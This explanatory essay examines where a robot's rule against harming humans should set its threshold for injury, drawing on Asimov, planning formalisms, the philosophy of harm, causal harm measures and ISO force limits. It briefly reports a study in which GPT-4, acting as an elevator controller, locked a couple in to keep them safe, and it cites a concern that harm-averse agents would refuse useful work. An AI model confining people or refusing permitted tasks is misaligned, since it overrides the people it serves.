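# Where the threshold for injury lies in a rule against harming humans

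## The rule and the words it depends on

The First Law of Robotics, which the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave to the robots in his stories, is "A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction ..." It overrides two other laws, on obeying human orders and on the robot's own survival, when they conflict with it. Asimov first set out all three in "Runaround" in March 1942, though he credited his editor, John W. Campbell, with formulating them in a conversation in December 1940, according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Laws of Robotics*. The laws were a device for generating plots, but engineers and computer scientists keep returning to the first because it puts into one sentence most of what people want from a machine that shares a room with them.

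The rule doesn't define how much harm to a person counts as a violation. A robot that crushes someone's hand has clearly broken the rule, but the wording leaves it unclear whether a robot that bumps an elbow, hums too loudly or makes a rude remark has broken it too.

The wording has a second oddity. "Injure" covers what the robot does, and "harm" covers what the robot must prevent. If harm is the wider notion, a literal-minded robot could get a man fired from his job (no injury there) but could not stand by while somebody else got him fired. Asimov probably intended nothing of the kind. The quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Law of Robotics* have him swapping the words freely: a 1944 story has "injure" in the first half and "injured" in the second, and a 1954 novel has a version with only "harm". Clarke, in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), read the stories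 as thought experiments in design and called the task of defining injury and harm "particularly problematic", partly because a robot with any grasp of human feelings would have to count psychological injury too. (The mind-reading robot in the 1941 story "Liar!" does count it, and tells people whatever they want to hear.)

### Injury, harm, hurt and offence

Everyday speech uses "injury", "harm", "hurt" and "offence" loosely, so they need defining before anyone can draw a line between them. An injury is damage to a person's body or mental health, such as a broken wrist. Harm is wider and includes anything that makes a person worse off or puts them in a bad state. Losing a job, for example, is a harm even if it causes no injury. Hurt is a brief pain or upset that leaves no damage, such as a stubbed toe. Offence is the affront a person feels at what somebody else says or does, such as a stranger's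 insult.

The categories overlap. Losing a job can cause depression, which is an injury, and a year of daily insults may do the same. Some philosophers also define the words differently. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, for example, defines an injury as a violation of someone's rights, so a boxer knocked down by a legal punch has not been injured, because he waived his right not to be punched.

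Arguments over whether a robot has broken the rule often mix up three questions. The first is which kinds of effect count, only injury or also hurt and offence. The second is how large the effect must be, which sets the threshold, the least effect on a person that counts as breaking the rule. The third is whose body or mind the effect should be measured on. Two people can agree that pain counts, and even on how much pain, and still disagree about a particular robot because one has a healthy adult in mind and the other a toddler.

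Likelihood complicates the threshold, since most acts only risk an injury. A robot carrying soup across a ward is very unlikely to scald anyone, but it could. If any chance of injury broke the rule, the robot could never move. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.

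The word "combination" doesn't specify how to weigh the likelihood of an injury against its severity. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie saves a girl, Gloria, from a tractor by snatching her up so fast that he knocks the breath out of her. That case is easy, because a certain small hurt prevents a probable death. It is harder when a robot must choose between a route with a one-in-five chance of bumping somebody's shin and a route with a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance of knocking somebody else down a flight of stairs. Clarke raised the general problem and found that the stories resolve it in ways that are inconsistent with each other and with the strict wording of the law.

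### One robot in a corridor

In a hypothetical case, a delivery robot about the size of a filing cabinet rolls down a hospital corridor at a slow walking pace. It brushes the hip of a nurse who hasn't cleared its path, and she doesn't look up. At the same speed, it rattles over a door sill beside a sleeping baby, who wakes and screams for several minutes. Then it brushes an 86-year-old man exactly as hard as it brushed the nurse. He has thin bones and poor balance, and he falls and breaks his hip.

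The robot behaved the same way in each case, but the results differed. It broke the rule in the man's case, on any reading that includes injury, and did not break it in the nurse's. The baby suffered a fright, which is a hurt at most. Whether that breaks the rule depends on whether hurt counts and how long a baby can scream before the rule is broken.

A threshold for injury can be uniform, with the same line for every human being, or relative, with a line that varies with the age, health or condition of the person affected. Either kind can limit the effect on the person or something the machine can measure and control, such as speed or force. "No broken bones" is a uniform limit on effects. It protects the nurse and the old man equally, but the robot can only keep to it by touching him more gently than it touches her. A single speed limit is also uniform, but it protects them unequally. A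 limit suited to the nurse would let the robot break the man's hip, while one low enough to protect him would make it move slowly around everyone. A rule can therefore be uniform about effects and relative about forces, and people who disagree about "one standard for all" may simply mean different things, some referring to the injury and others to the force.

The example of the baby also raises the possibility that the same effect should count differently for different people. Perhaps ten minutes of fear is too much for an infant, even if it matters little for an adult. The threshold would then be entirely relative to the person, which would need a justification beyond the fact that some bodies are more easily injured.

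### Writing the rule down for a machine

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to turn the First Law into something a program could follow. They first asked how to formalise the "rich, but informal" notion of harm. Their other three questions depend on the answer: how an agent could avoid harmful actions without endless computation, how it should resolve conflicts between its goals and the need to avoid harm, and when it should stop a human from harming herself.

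In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves the steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files. To prevent such outcomes, they added two kinds of constraint to classical planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a goal.

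The stronger constraint, *dont-disturb*, forbids the agent to make a given condition false. If $W_0$ is the world at the start and $W_j$ is the world after the plan's $j$-th action, a plan satisfies *dont-disturb(C)* when every instance of C that holds in $W_0$ also holds in every later $W_j$. The weaker constraint, *restore*, lets the agent make a condition false temporarily, as long as it is true again by the end of the plan, and doesn't apply if the goal itself requires the condition to be false. *Dont-disturb* overrides a direct order, as the First Law does. If the condition is that no file may be deleted without a tape backup, an agent ordered to clear the disk must back up each file to tape before deleting it, or refuse to delete it.

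This works well for files but is harder to apply to people. The obvious constraint is *dont-disturb(uninjured(x))*, but the planner would work the same way with "unhurt" or "unoffended", and the formalism gives no basis for choosing among them. A single condition also can't represent degrees of injury. It is either true or false, so if a bruise makes "uninjured" false, a bruise and a fractured skull are the same violation. Worse, the constraint protects only conditions that hold at the start. A patient who arrives with a broken wrist is already not "uninjured", so the robot could break her leg without violating anything. Finer conditions, perhaps one for each body part or grade of severity, would address this, but whoever writes them would have to decide where the thresholds lie.

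Weld and Etzioni knew they could allow for degrees by ranking possible states of the world from better to worse and telling the agent to aim high. They declined mainly because an agent looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan. They also assumed that the agent knows the starting state completely, that nothing else changes the world and that every action has a certain outcome, so they did not have to account for likelihood. None of these assumptions holds for the corridor robot. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge these limits. They present the two constraints as an illustration of the technical issues and end by asking whether these are the "right" way to represent harm at all. They do raise the question of amount near the end, in a passage on using up resources, where they write that to make an omelet one has to break some eggs, and "The question is, 'How many?'"

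They were even more pessimistic about the second half of the law, the duty to prevent harm. An agent that took it seriously might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could avert, and they guessed that users would find this "extremely annoying". The lack of a threshold causes the most trouble here, because somebody is always about to suffer a small harm.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts a dialogue in which GPT-4 played an elevator controller under Asimov's laws. The model decided to shut the doors and lock a couple inside to keep them safe. It let them out only after a later prompt told it that time had passed, reasoning that more confinement risked doing more harm than good. The paper also found that models disagree more often about whether an action complies with a rule when the rule's wording is ambiguous.

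Other researchers have kept trying to define harm formally. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, for example, compares what happens to a person with a default level of well-being. Robotics laboratories have mostly been more empirical, testing whether a model's judgment matches people's. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced a set of such tests called ASIMOV. A successor from Google DeepMind includes ASIMOV-Injury, which tests whether models can recognise physical risk and judge the severity of injuries from text, images and video. According to the summary in *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, models recognised such dangers better in text than in video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body. These tests can show whether a machine draws the line where people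 do, but they help less where people disagree.

### Lines that other fields have drawn

Medicine, law and safety engineering each had to decide what counts as an injury for their own purposes, long before anyone needed a definition for robots.

Public health agencies include a threshold in their definition of injury. The entry *Injury*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes a bodily lesion that results when energy reaches the body in amounts or at rates beyond the "threshold of physiological tolerance". Kalkhoven, Impellizzeri and colleagues explain why a threshold is unavoidable in *Towards High-Accuracy Athletic Injury Predictions Using a First-Principles Modelling Approach* (2026). Ordinary training damages muscle and bone, and much of that damage prompts the tissue to rebuild itself, so if all tissue damage were injury, every athlete would be injured soon after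 starting to train. They let damage $D$ run from 0 (intact) to 1 (complete failure) and say that an injury occurs when $D$ exceeds a critical value $D_c$. For a single blow, the equivalent condition is $L > S_c$, where $L$ is the load and $S_c$ is the critical strength of the tissue.

That inequality also explains the old man's hip. Injury is defined the same way for him and the nurse, but his $S_c$ is lower, so a smaller load injures him. Kalkhoven and colleagues concede that the critical value is difficult to choose and must be set separately for each tissue. For bone, the appearance of a crack might mark it.

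These definitions help little with psychological harm, which leaves no lesion. The nearest equivalent to a lesion is how long the effect lasts. *Psychological Harm in High-Fidelity Simulation*, an analysis of how different disciplines use the term, reports that psychological harm generally means a lasting disruption of a person's identity, coping and emotional functioning, as opposed to "transient distress". By that standard, the baby in the corridor was not psychologically harmed.

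American criminal law sets one of its thresholds for injury far lower. Congress's 1983 definition of "bodily injury", in the U.S. Code's title *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, includes a bruise, physical pain and any other injury to the body "no matter how temporary", so a stubbed toe would qualify. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, has applied the same wording. The law can set this threshold so low because it also has higher ones, which a robot with only one rule lacks, and because a prosecutor must prove more than the injury itself.

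Some of those higher thresholds depend on who the victim is. Under the U.S. Code's section *Assaults within maritime and territorial jurisdiction*, an assault that causes "substantial" bodily injury, such as a temporary but substantial loss of the use of a limb, carries up to five years in prison if the victim is under sixteen. Congress added that provision in 1994 and extended it to spouses and partners in 2013. For any other adult, the separate offence based on the result of the assault requires "serious" bodily injury. The threshold is therefore relative in the full sense, because a lesser injury counts for more when the victim is a child, spouse or partner.

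Engineers no longer aim for zero risk. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the "current values of society". Their guide warns that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protection from all hazards. It also tells drafters to begin by identifying a product's likely users, including "vulnerable consumers", who are at greater risk because of age, physical or mental condition, or other factors. It gives no figure for how hard a machine may push any of these people.

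Robin Murphy and David Woods, who study how people work with robots, proposed replacing the First Law with a duty on humans. Ohio State News reported in *Want responsible robotics?* that their version forbids deploying a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the "highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics". This sensibly makes humans responsible, since a robot cannot be held responsible in court. But the people who write the standards must still decide how much harm is too much, including in the cases of the nurse, the baby and the old man.

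## When an effect is too small to count

Philosophers have argued for decades about what harm is. Two small events in the hospital corridor can test whether any of their definitions also settles how much harm breaks the rule. First, the delivery robot bumps a nurse's hip, which stings for a second and shows no mark. Later, it rolls round a blind corner in front of a visitor, who jumps, is briefly alarmed and has forgotten it by the time he reaches the lift.

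### Worse off or badly off

On the counterfactual comparative account, as Hanna (2015) puts it in *Harm*, an event harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. Both small events count as harms by this test, because the bump gave the nurse a sting, the surprise gave the visitor a fright, and their days would otherwise have been the same.

Hanna accepts results like this. In one of his cases, the Joker talks Batman out of giving Robin some golf clubs, and Hanna concludes that the Joker harms Robin, "but just a little bit". Justin Klocksiem, who also defends the account, thinks losses that trivial don't amount to genuine harm. For anyone who agrees with Klocksiem, Hanna suggests amending the account to require that the event make things worse "by at least a certain amount". The amendment leaves that amount unspecified, and the robot's designers need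 to know it.

The account should also worry people who build robots, because whether an act counts as harm can depend on what the machine would have done instead. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which a hot-tempered basketball coach chokes someone he would otherwise have attacked even more violently. On one reading of the account, the choking benefits her. By the same reasoning, a robot that shoves the nurse benefits her if its fallback routine was to ram her.

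Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, prefers a historical account, which compares the person's condition with what it was before. This gives the right answer about the coach, whose victim is worse off than she was a minute earlier. It also handles an old Wisconsin case in which two separate fires merged and burned down a house. Either fire would have destroyed the house alone, but each helped to make the owner worse off than before. For small events, though, the change of comparison makes no difference, because the nurse's hip hurts now and didn't a second ago.

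Perry holds that some setbacks to a person's interests are not harms, so he can add a test of significance. Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, doubts that such a test can simply be added, because "where to set the threshold reopens the question of what harm is." If harm means falling below some minimum of overall welfare, a billionaire who breaks his leg has suffered no harm, because he is still doing very well. Separate minimums for money, health and so on would avoid that result, but somebody would have to justify each one.

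Shiffrin's own account does not rely on comparisons. She takes harm to be a condition that clashes with a person's will, and Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, quotes her as requiring "a substantial clash or a severe gulf". Those adjectives suggest a threshold, but it can't be very high, because she also counts ordinary pains as harms. The nurse's sting probably meets it. The visitor's fright is a less clear case because it came from his belief that the robot was about to hit him. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that distress that comes from a belief, unlike pain, does not in itself give anyone a claim against the person who caused it. Shiffrin, however, regards at least one such state, grief, as a harm.

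Elizabeth Harman, who also defends a non-comparative account, identifies harm with states that are worse in some respect than bodily health, such as cuts, burns, disease and pain. On her account, the sting counts as a harm but not the fright, though Shiffrin asks why harm should be limited to health.

Rabenberg considers a version that gives each component of well-being its own "acceptability threshold", which might differ from person to person. That would be a relative threshold, ready-made. He rejects the account behind it, partly because a genius whom a brain injury reduces to average intelligence has surely suffered harm without falling below any acceptable level. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, handles such cases by combining the approaches. A person with welfare $W$ suffers harm if and only if

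$$W < T \quad \text{or} \quad W < C,$$

where $T$ is a fixed threshold and $C$ is a baseline, which in Unruh's version is how well off the person was before. The genius now counts. But so does any healthy person whose well-being dips at all, so $T$ no longer keeps small effects out.

Hanna and Rabenberg would see nothing wrong with this because they want small harms to count as harms. Hanna can do so without difficulty, since on his view calling something a harm implies nothing about how much it matters morally. But a robot that must not harm anyone is forbidden to cause even harms that matter very little, so if a one-second sting is a harm, causing one breaks the rule.

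### Feinberg's exclusion of hurts

In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg seems to supply the missing threshold. He treats harm as the invasion of an interest, and says that a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Some interests are in things everyone needs, such as health. Others rest on deep and stable wants, such as raising a family or writing a book. A passing desire to go to the cinema creates no interest, and people are often disappointed or frustrated "without suffering harm". In a later passage, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023), he sorts "unhappy but not necessarily harmful experiences" into those that hurt and those that offend. The nurse's sting and the visitor's fright are both experiences of this kind.

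It isn't obvious, though, why people would have no interest in avoiding pain. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, defends an account modelled on Feinberg's, yet says it "seems clear" that we do have such interests, and defines a hurt as something that always sets back at least one of them. On his account, stubbing his toe on his own desk isn't a harm because harm must also be wrongful, and nobody has wronged him. The wrongfulness requirement doesn't help much with robots. If the hospital ran the machine carelessly, the nurse's sting may well be wrongful, and then it is a harm however slight. Cohen accepts that harms can be tiny. He thinks a guest who insists on making an unwelcome speech in your home harms you, though not enough to call the police.

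A better reply for Feinberg is that a second of pain doesn't set back the nurse's real interests, since her health, work and plans are all intact. That seems right, but it makes the exclusion depend on quantity. An hour of the same pain would make her miss part of a shift, and a month of it might make her lose her job. The exclusion also depends on what she is doing, since the same jolt would matter a great deal if she were drawing up an injection. So Feinberg's exclusion holds for these two events only because the hurts are so small, and he gives no figure for how large a hurt must be to set back an interest.

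In political philosophy, McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi propose a stricter exclusion in *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (2025). They want a definition narrow enough that a liberal state can forbid harm without forbidding everything that upsets people. They argue that a living thing is harmed only if bodily damage or its surroundings impair its capacities to meet its needs, and they treat pain as a fallible symptom of something wrong. This definition excludes stings and frights, however intense, and perhaps most bruises. The drawback is that a robot could hurt someone quite badly without harming her under this definition, provided it did not impair her capacity to eat, move or think.

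### The default as a threshold

The causal definition of Beckers and colleagues gives the threshold an explicit place. Let $u(o)$ be how good an outcome $o$ is for a person, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let $d$ be a default utility. An action harms her when two conditions hold:

1. The actual outcome is below the default, $u(o) < d$.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused $o$ rather than a better outcome $o'$.

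"Caused" has a technical sense here that lets us hold other facts fixed. If a man dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him, the heart attack counts as the cause of his death, even though the cannonball would have killed him anyway.

A later paper by the same authors, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, adds an amount. Compared with the alternative outcome $o'$, the harm is

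$$h = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\bigr),$$

and if there are several alternatives, the largest value counts. The table applies this to the corridor with invented utilities. The alternative in each case is that the robot waits and touches nobody.

| What happens | Utility | Harm if $d = 1$ | Harm if $d = 0.95$ | Harm if $d = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-second sting | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
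| Bruise | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Broken hip | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

The events are the same in every column. With a default of 1, the sting breaks a rule against harm. With 0.95, the injury must be at least a bruise, and with 0.5, only the broken hip counts. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which gives a rival causal account, makes much the same point, describing the definition as applying "a cut-off using a default utility".

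Beckers and colleagues regard flexibility in choosing the default as a virtue. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where the waiter can expect one, but not in a European country where he can't. The causal structure and the money are the same in both cases, but the default differs. They give no general method for choosing the default, because reasonable people disagree about it. *Quantifying Harm* also allows the default to be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party normally bring a present worth $15 to $20, a present in that range is neither a harm nor a benefit. A similar range for robots might cover the jostling that people already expect in a busy corridor.

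The choice of default can reverse a decision. Suppose a patient can stay on a medicine that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that cures her completely but kills her with a small probability $p$. If the default is full health, the medicine does harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of $p$, so the surgery is less harmful. If she has grown used to her condition and the default is 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the surgery an expected harm of $0.5p$, so the medicine is less harmful.

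Beckers and colleagues warn against defining the default as whatever would have happened if the machine had done nothing. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but doctors prefer the first because it never kills. If the default is no treatment, the first harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, those it kills who would have recovered by themselves. But with that default, a hospital that treats nobody also harms nobody. The same is true of a robot that never leaves its charging bay, even if patients are waiting for the medicine it was supposed to bring.

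### A ban or a scale

With the default at 1, an absolute ban forbids almost everything the robot is for. It couldn't use a busy corridor or help with an injection. This is partly because many useful acts hurt someone for her own good. Eggleston's example is a parent who holds a struggling child still for a vaccination, which harms the child in one respect but probably not all things considered.

Beckers and colleagues have a similar concept, strict harm. In their example, a self-driving car can't stop in time and steers into a safety fence. Its passenger, Bob, is injured, though less badly than if the car had hit the stationary vehicle ahead. The car harms Bob but doesn't strictly harm him, because its only alternative was worse. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If that option is added to the model, the car has strictly harmed him.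 What a ban on strict harm forbids therefore depends on which options the designers included. The ban would still forbid the corridor robot from bumping the nurse, who gets no benefit from it because the medicine is for somebody else.

Raising the cut-off solves this but lets small harms accumulate. With the default at 0.5, the rule allows the robot to bruise people all day. Derek Parfit describes a more extreme case, the "harmless torturers", in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, and together the presses cause agony. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a dozen robots that each knock the same patient's bed every few minutes through the night.

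A limit on the total effect on each person over an hour or a day would handle the case of the bed, but each robot would need to know what the others had already done to that person. The limit wouldn't cover small harms spread over many people, such as one bump each for ten thousand visitors, and people disagree about whether those add up to anything serious.

The remaining design gives up the ban and weighs harms against each other and against the good the robot does. It needs no threshold for injury, because a harm as small as a sting gets very little weight. Asimov's robots sometimes work like this. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury has a casually worded order to fetch selenium and an unusually strong drive to protect itself. It circles the selenium pool at the distance where the two "potentials" balance. One of the men breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, because the robot's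 duty to protect humans outweighs both.

Norcross takes this view of morality in general. As Eggleston explains it, he thinks acts are only better or worse than one another, with no basic fact about whether an act is wrong or whether it harms someone. In one of Norcross's cases, a scientist seats a woman at a desk with buttons numbered 0 to 99. If she presses nothing, a stranger will suffer excruciating pain. Button 99 reduces the pain very slightly, 98 a little more, and so on down to 0, which prevents it. She presses 99. On a scale, that ranks above doing nothing and below pressing any of the other 99 buttons, but there is no plain answer to whether she broke a rule against harm. Eggleston objects that people need an answer, in the law of injury for instance. A hospital that had to report every violation by its robots would also need one.

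Adding up harms on a scale also creates a problem. If a headache has any weight, enough headaches outweigh a death, which most people find very hard to accept. Norcross (1997) made this problem well known in *Comparing Harms*. Frances Kamm, as Shiffrin reports, suggests that small harms sometimes drop out altogether. If one of two people must lose a leg to a runaway trolley, it shouldn't matter that one of them would also get a sore throat. Beckers and colleagues instead add up everyone's harm and then impose a penalty if the average harm to some identifiable group, which may be a single person, exceeds the general average by more than an amount $\beta$. This prevents the total from justifying one person's ruin to spare many others trivial harms, but somebody still has to choose the threshold $\beta$.

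Comparing options in pairs can fail to produce a ranking. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe three tuberculosis treatments where, under the counterfactual definition, B is less harmful than A and C is less harmful than B, yet C is more harmful than A. Such a cycle can arise whenever people judge treatments by how many patients would have done better on the other one. Suppose a third of patients do best on C, then B, then A; a third on B, then A, then C; and a third on A, then C, then B. Two-thirds do better on B than on A, two-thirds on C than on B, and two-thirds on A than on C. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities instead, which always gives a consistent order.

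A mixture looks more workable than any of the pure designs. The robot would be absolutely banned from causing harm above a fairly high threshold. Below it, the robot would weigh small harms against the purpose of the task and keep a running total of them for each person. This design still needs a threshold, but the threshold is no longer the only limit on harm.

### Small chances, many times

So far the robot has known what its actions would do. A ban on every risk of injury would keep it from moving, so the natural step is to ignore chances of injury below some cut-off, such as 1 in 10,000.

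In 2006 Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued that this step creates a problem for moral theories with absolute prohibitions. Suppose each trip down the corridor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bruising someone, and the trips are independent. One trip is well under the cut-off, but eleven trips together have a chance of about 1.1 in 10,000, which is over it. The rule therefore permits each trip but forbids the eleven together, even though making all eleven just consists of making each one.

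Over a longer period, the gap becomes enormous. The chance of at least one bruise in 100,000 trips is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{100{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63.$$

So over 100,000 trips, the robot has about a 63% chance of bruising somebody at least once, and about a 26% chance of doing so more than once, even if it never takes a forbidden risk. At 200 trips a day, one robot would make that many trips in 500 days, and a fleet of twenty would make them in 25.

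People tend to ignore very small chances. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a driverless car. At the speed limit, the chance of a fatal crash on a trip is 1 in a million, and at 80% of the limit it is half that. They give a fast, safe trip a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and death minus a million. Driving slowly then has the higher expected utility, about 0.4 compared with 0, but most people want the faster car. Beckers and colleagues account for this with a weighting function that turns the tiny probability into zero.

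The same idea explains a puzzle of Norcross's. People judge one death worse than five million headaches, and five million headaches worse than five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death by driving to the pharmacy. But if poisonous gas exposes five million people to the same risk, they judge that worse than one certain death. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people round the familiar risk down to nothing and exaggerate the frightening one.

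That is plausible as psychology but a poor guide for whoever programs the machine. Five million one-in-a-million risks mean about five deaths, whether the cause is gas or traffic. A passenger may never notice the difference between the faster car and the slower one, but over ten million trips the manufacturer will see about ten deaths with the faster car and about five with the slower.

A better method is to set a limit for the whole period and divide it up. Keeping the chance of any bruise in 100,000 trips below 1% requires a chance of no more than about 1 in 10 million per trip. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses this method in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that uses an AI coding agent. The safety case defines "unacceptable harm" as a loss of more than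 $10 million, any death or more than one casualty, over the lifetime of the products made with the agent. It divides the possible harms into branches, each with a share of the permitted probability. Harms from human malice, for example, must have a probability below 1 in 20,000. Every scenario belongs to exactly one branch, so the shares can be added.

This avoids the problem of the eleven trips because the limit applies to the total from the start. But the answer depends on the period over which the total is counted. A limit per robot lets a hospital double its risk by buying a second robot, while a limit per hospital makes each robot in a large fleet move more cautiously than a robot working alone.

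### No sharp line between a touch and a blow

Even a perfectly predictable robot would face the problem of vagueness. It could press on someone's arm with a force of one newton, roughly the weight of an apple, and add one newton with each push until it reached 500. The first push would be a touch and the last plainly a blow, but nobody could identify the push at which one became the other, and it seems absurd that a single newton could make the difference. The same problem arises if the robot frightens someone for one second longer each time.

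The political theorist John Horton argued that there is no uncontroversial way to separate harmful actions from harmless ones, which is a problem for any theory of toleration that relies on an agreed distinction. Cohen replies that there are plenty of clear cases on both sides, and that people can reason by analogy from these to the unclear ones. He welcomes the lack of a sharp boundary because it forces people to think before they call something a harm. A judge has time to hear both sides and reason this way, but a robot with a tenth of a second to decide whether to brake needs a numerical threshold.

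Rule-makers can choose the number, as they do with speed limits. A limit of 30 miles an hour is useful even though driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly that speed, but a limit of 300 would make no sense. The clear cases restrict where the line can go, and rule-makers pick a point within the unclear region. The choice can look arbitrary, as in RobotCorp's definition, under which two casualties are unacceptable but one is apparently acceptable.

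The consequences of a mistake can guide the choice of a threshold within the unclear region, since a line set too low slows deliveries and one set too high lets people get hurt. A hospital has good reason to choose a point near the low end of the region, while a warehouse full of trained adults in protective clothing could reasonably choose a higher one.

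## Bumps and blows

Engineers who put robots next to factory workers already use numerical limits on how hard a machine may push a person. Some of those limits come from volunteers, who let an instrument press on them and said when the pressure began to hurt. Pain is a cautious threshold, because most people feel it well before a bruise forms. Some researchers think it is too cautious and have tried to find the load at which damage starts.

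### From a touch to a fracture

As a robot presses harder on a nurse's forearm, the pressure starts to hurt, but the pain stops when the robot backs off. More force causes a bruise or swelling, then a wound that needs treatment, and eventually a broken bone.

A workable threshold for injury lies somewhere between touch and fracture, because a robot that may never touch people would not be useful, and one that may do anything short of breaking a bone would not be safe. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), which funds much of the research on robot collisions, uses two thresholds in this range. Its *Medical/biomechanical requirements* sets the limit at either the pain threshold, where pressure starts to feel painful, or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise. Which one applies depends on the risk of a collision in the particular workplace.

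Higher up, the order depends on what the scale is for. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) sorts injuries by the care they need and whether they heal. S0 means no visible injury and includes pain that subsides. S1 covers cuts that need first aid, S2 covers broken bones and damaged tendons that need a doctor, S3 covers irreversible injuries such as amputations, and S4 covers fatal injuries. These classes are coarse, since a broken finger and a broken thigh bone are both S2. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which trauma researchers use, runs from 1 for minor injuries to 6 for maximal ones and has no grade for pain without damage.

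### Asking people when it hurts

The best-known pain limits come from a study that researchers at the University of Mainz finished for DGUV in 2014. They tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. An instrument pushed a small plunger against 29 points on each person's body, slowly increasing the force until the person felt pain.

The results varied widely between parts of the body and between people. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the median pain threshold on the chewing muscle was 15 newtons (N), roughly the weight of one and a half kilograms of flour. A tenth of the volunteers felt pain there at 9 N or less, and another tenth only at 26 N or more. On the pad of the index finger, the median was 58 N, and the middle 80 percent of volunteers had thresholds between 35 and 102 N. Men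 and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference among these volunteers.

The volunteers stopped each test as soon as it hurt, but the plunger still left 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements, or about one in 750. All of them were on the pelvis, thigh or calf. Pain therefore nearly always comes before damage, and DGUV treats the pain threshold as a safe limit for healthy people. It warns that the results don't readily carry over to people who are ill.

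In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It lists the highest permitted force and pressure for each part of the body. The pressure limits are set at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds in the Mainz data, so three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at that pressure. The limits therefore allow a little pain for most people, although engineers often describe them as "no pain".

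DGUV's safety institute drew up the first force limits from published injury data, and a Korean impact study, *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, classes them as limits for the onset of injury. The most widely used limits in the field therefore mix two of the candidate thresholds, pain for pressure and slight injury for force.

All the Mainz tests used slow pressing, whereas a collision starts with a quick blow. People tolerate more force if it lasts only a moment, so for contacts shorter than half a second the specification doubles the limits everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that ISO has since moved these limits, unchanged, into an annex of its main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025. The new standard also applies the term "collaborative"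 only to the whole application, not to the robot itself, which makes sense because the same arm is harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a knife.

### From force to speed

A robot can't choose the force of an accident in advance, but it can limit its speed. The standard connects the two with a simple model of a collision, in which the robot and the body part are two masses and the flesh between them is a spring. The model needs five quantities:

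- $v$, the robot's speed towards the person, in metres per second
- $F$, the largest permitted force, in newtons
- $k$, the stiffness of the flesh, in newtons per metre
- $m_R$, the robot's effective mass, which is the share of its mass that takes part in the collision, in kilograms
- $m_H$, the effective mass of the body part, in kilograms

Effective mass can differ a lot from actual mass. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the standard assigns it 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. A standing person's thigh is assigned the full 75 kg of the body because it can't swing out of the way. A robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts, plus the mass of its load, so an arm with 8 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper has an effective mass of 4 kg.

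When the robot hits, the flesh compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, $v_*$. Momentum stays the same, so

$$m_R v = (m_R + m_H)\,v_*.$$

By that moment the two masses have lost some of their kinetic energy:

$$\Delta K = \tfrac{1}{2} m_R v^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_R + m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2.$$

The lost energy has gone into compressing the flesh. A spring under a force $F$ stores the energy $F^2/2k$. Setting the two equal and solving for $v$ gives the speed at which the force just reaches its limit:

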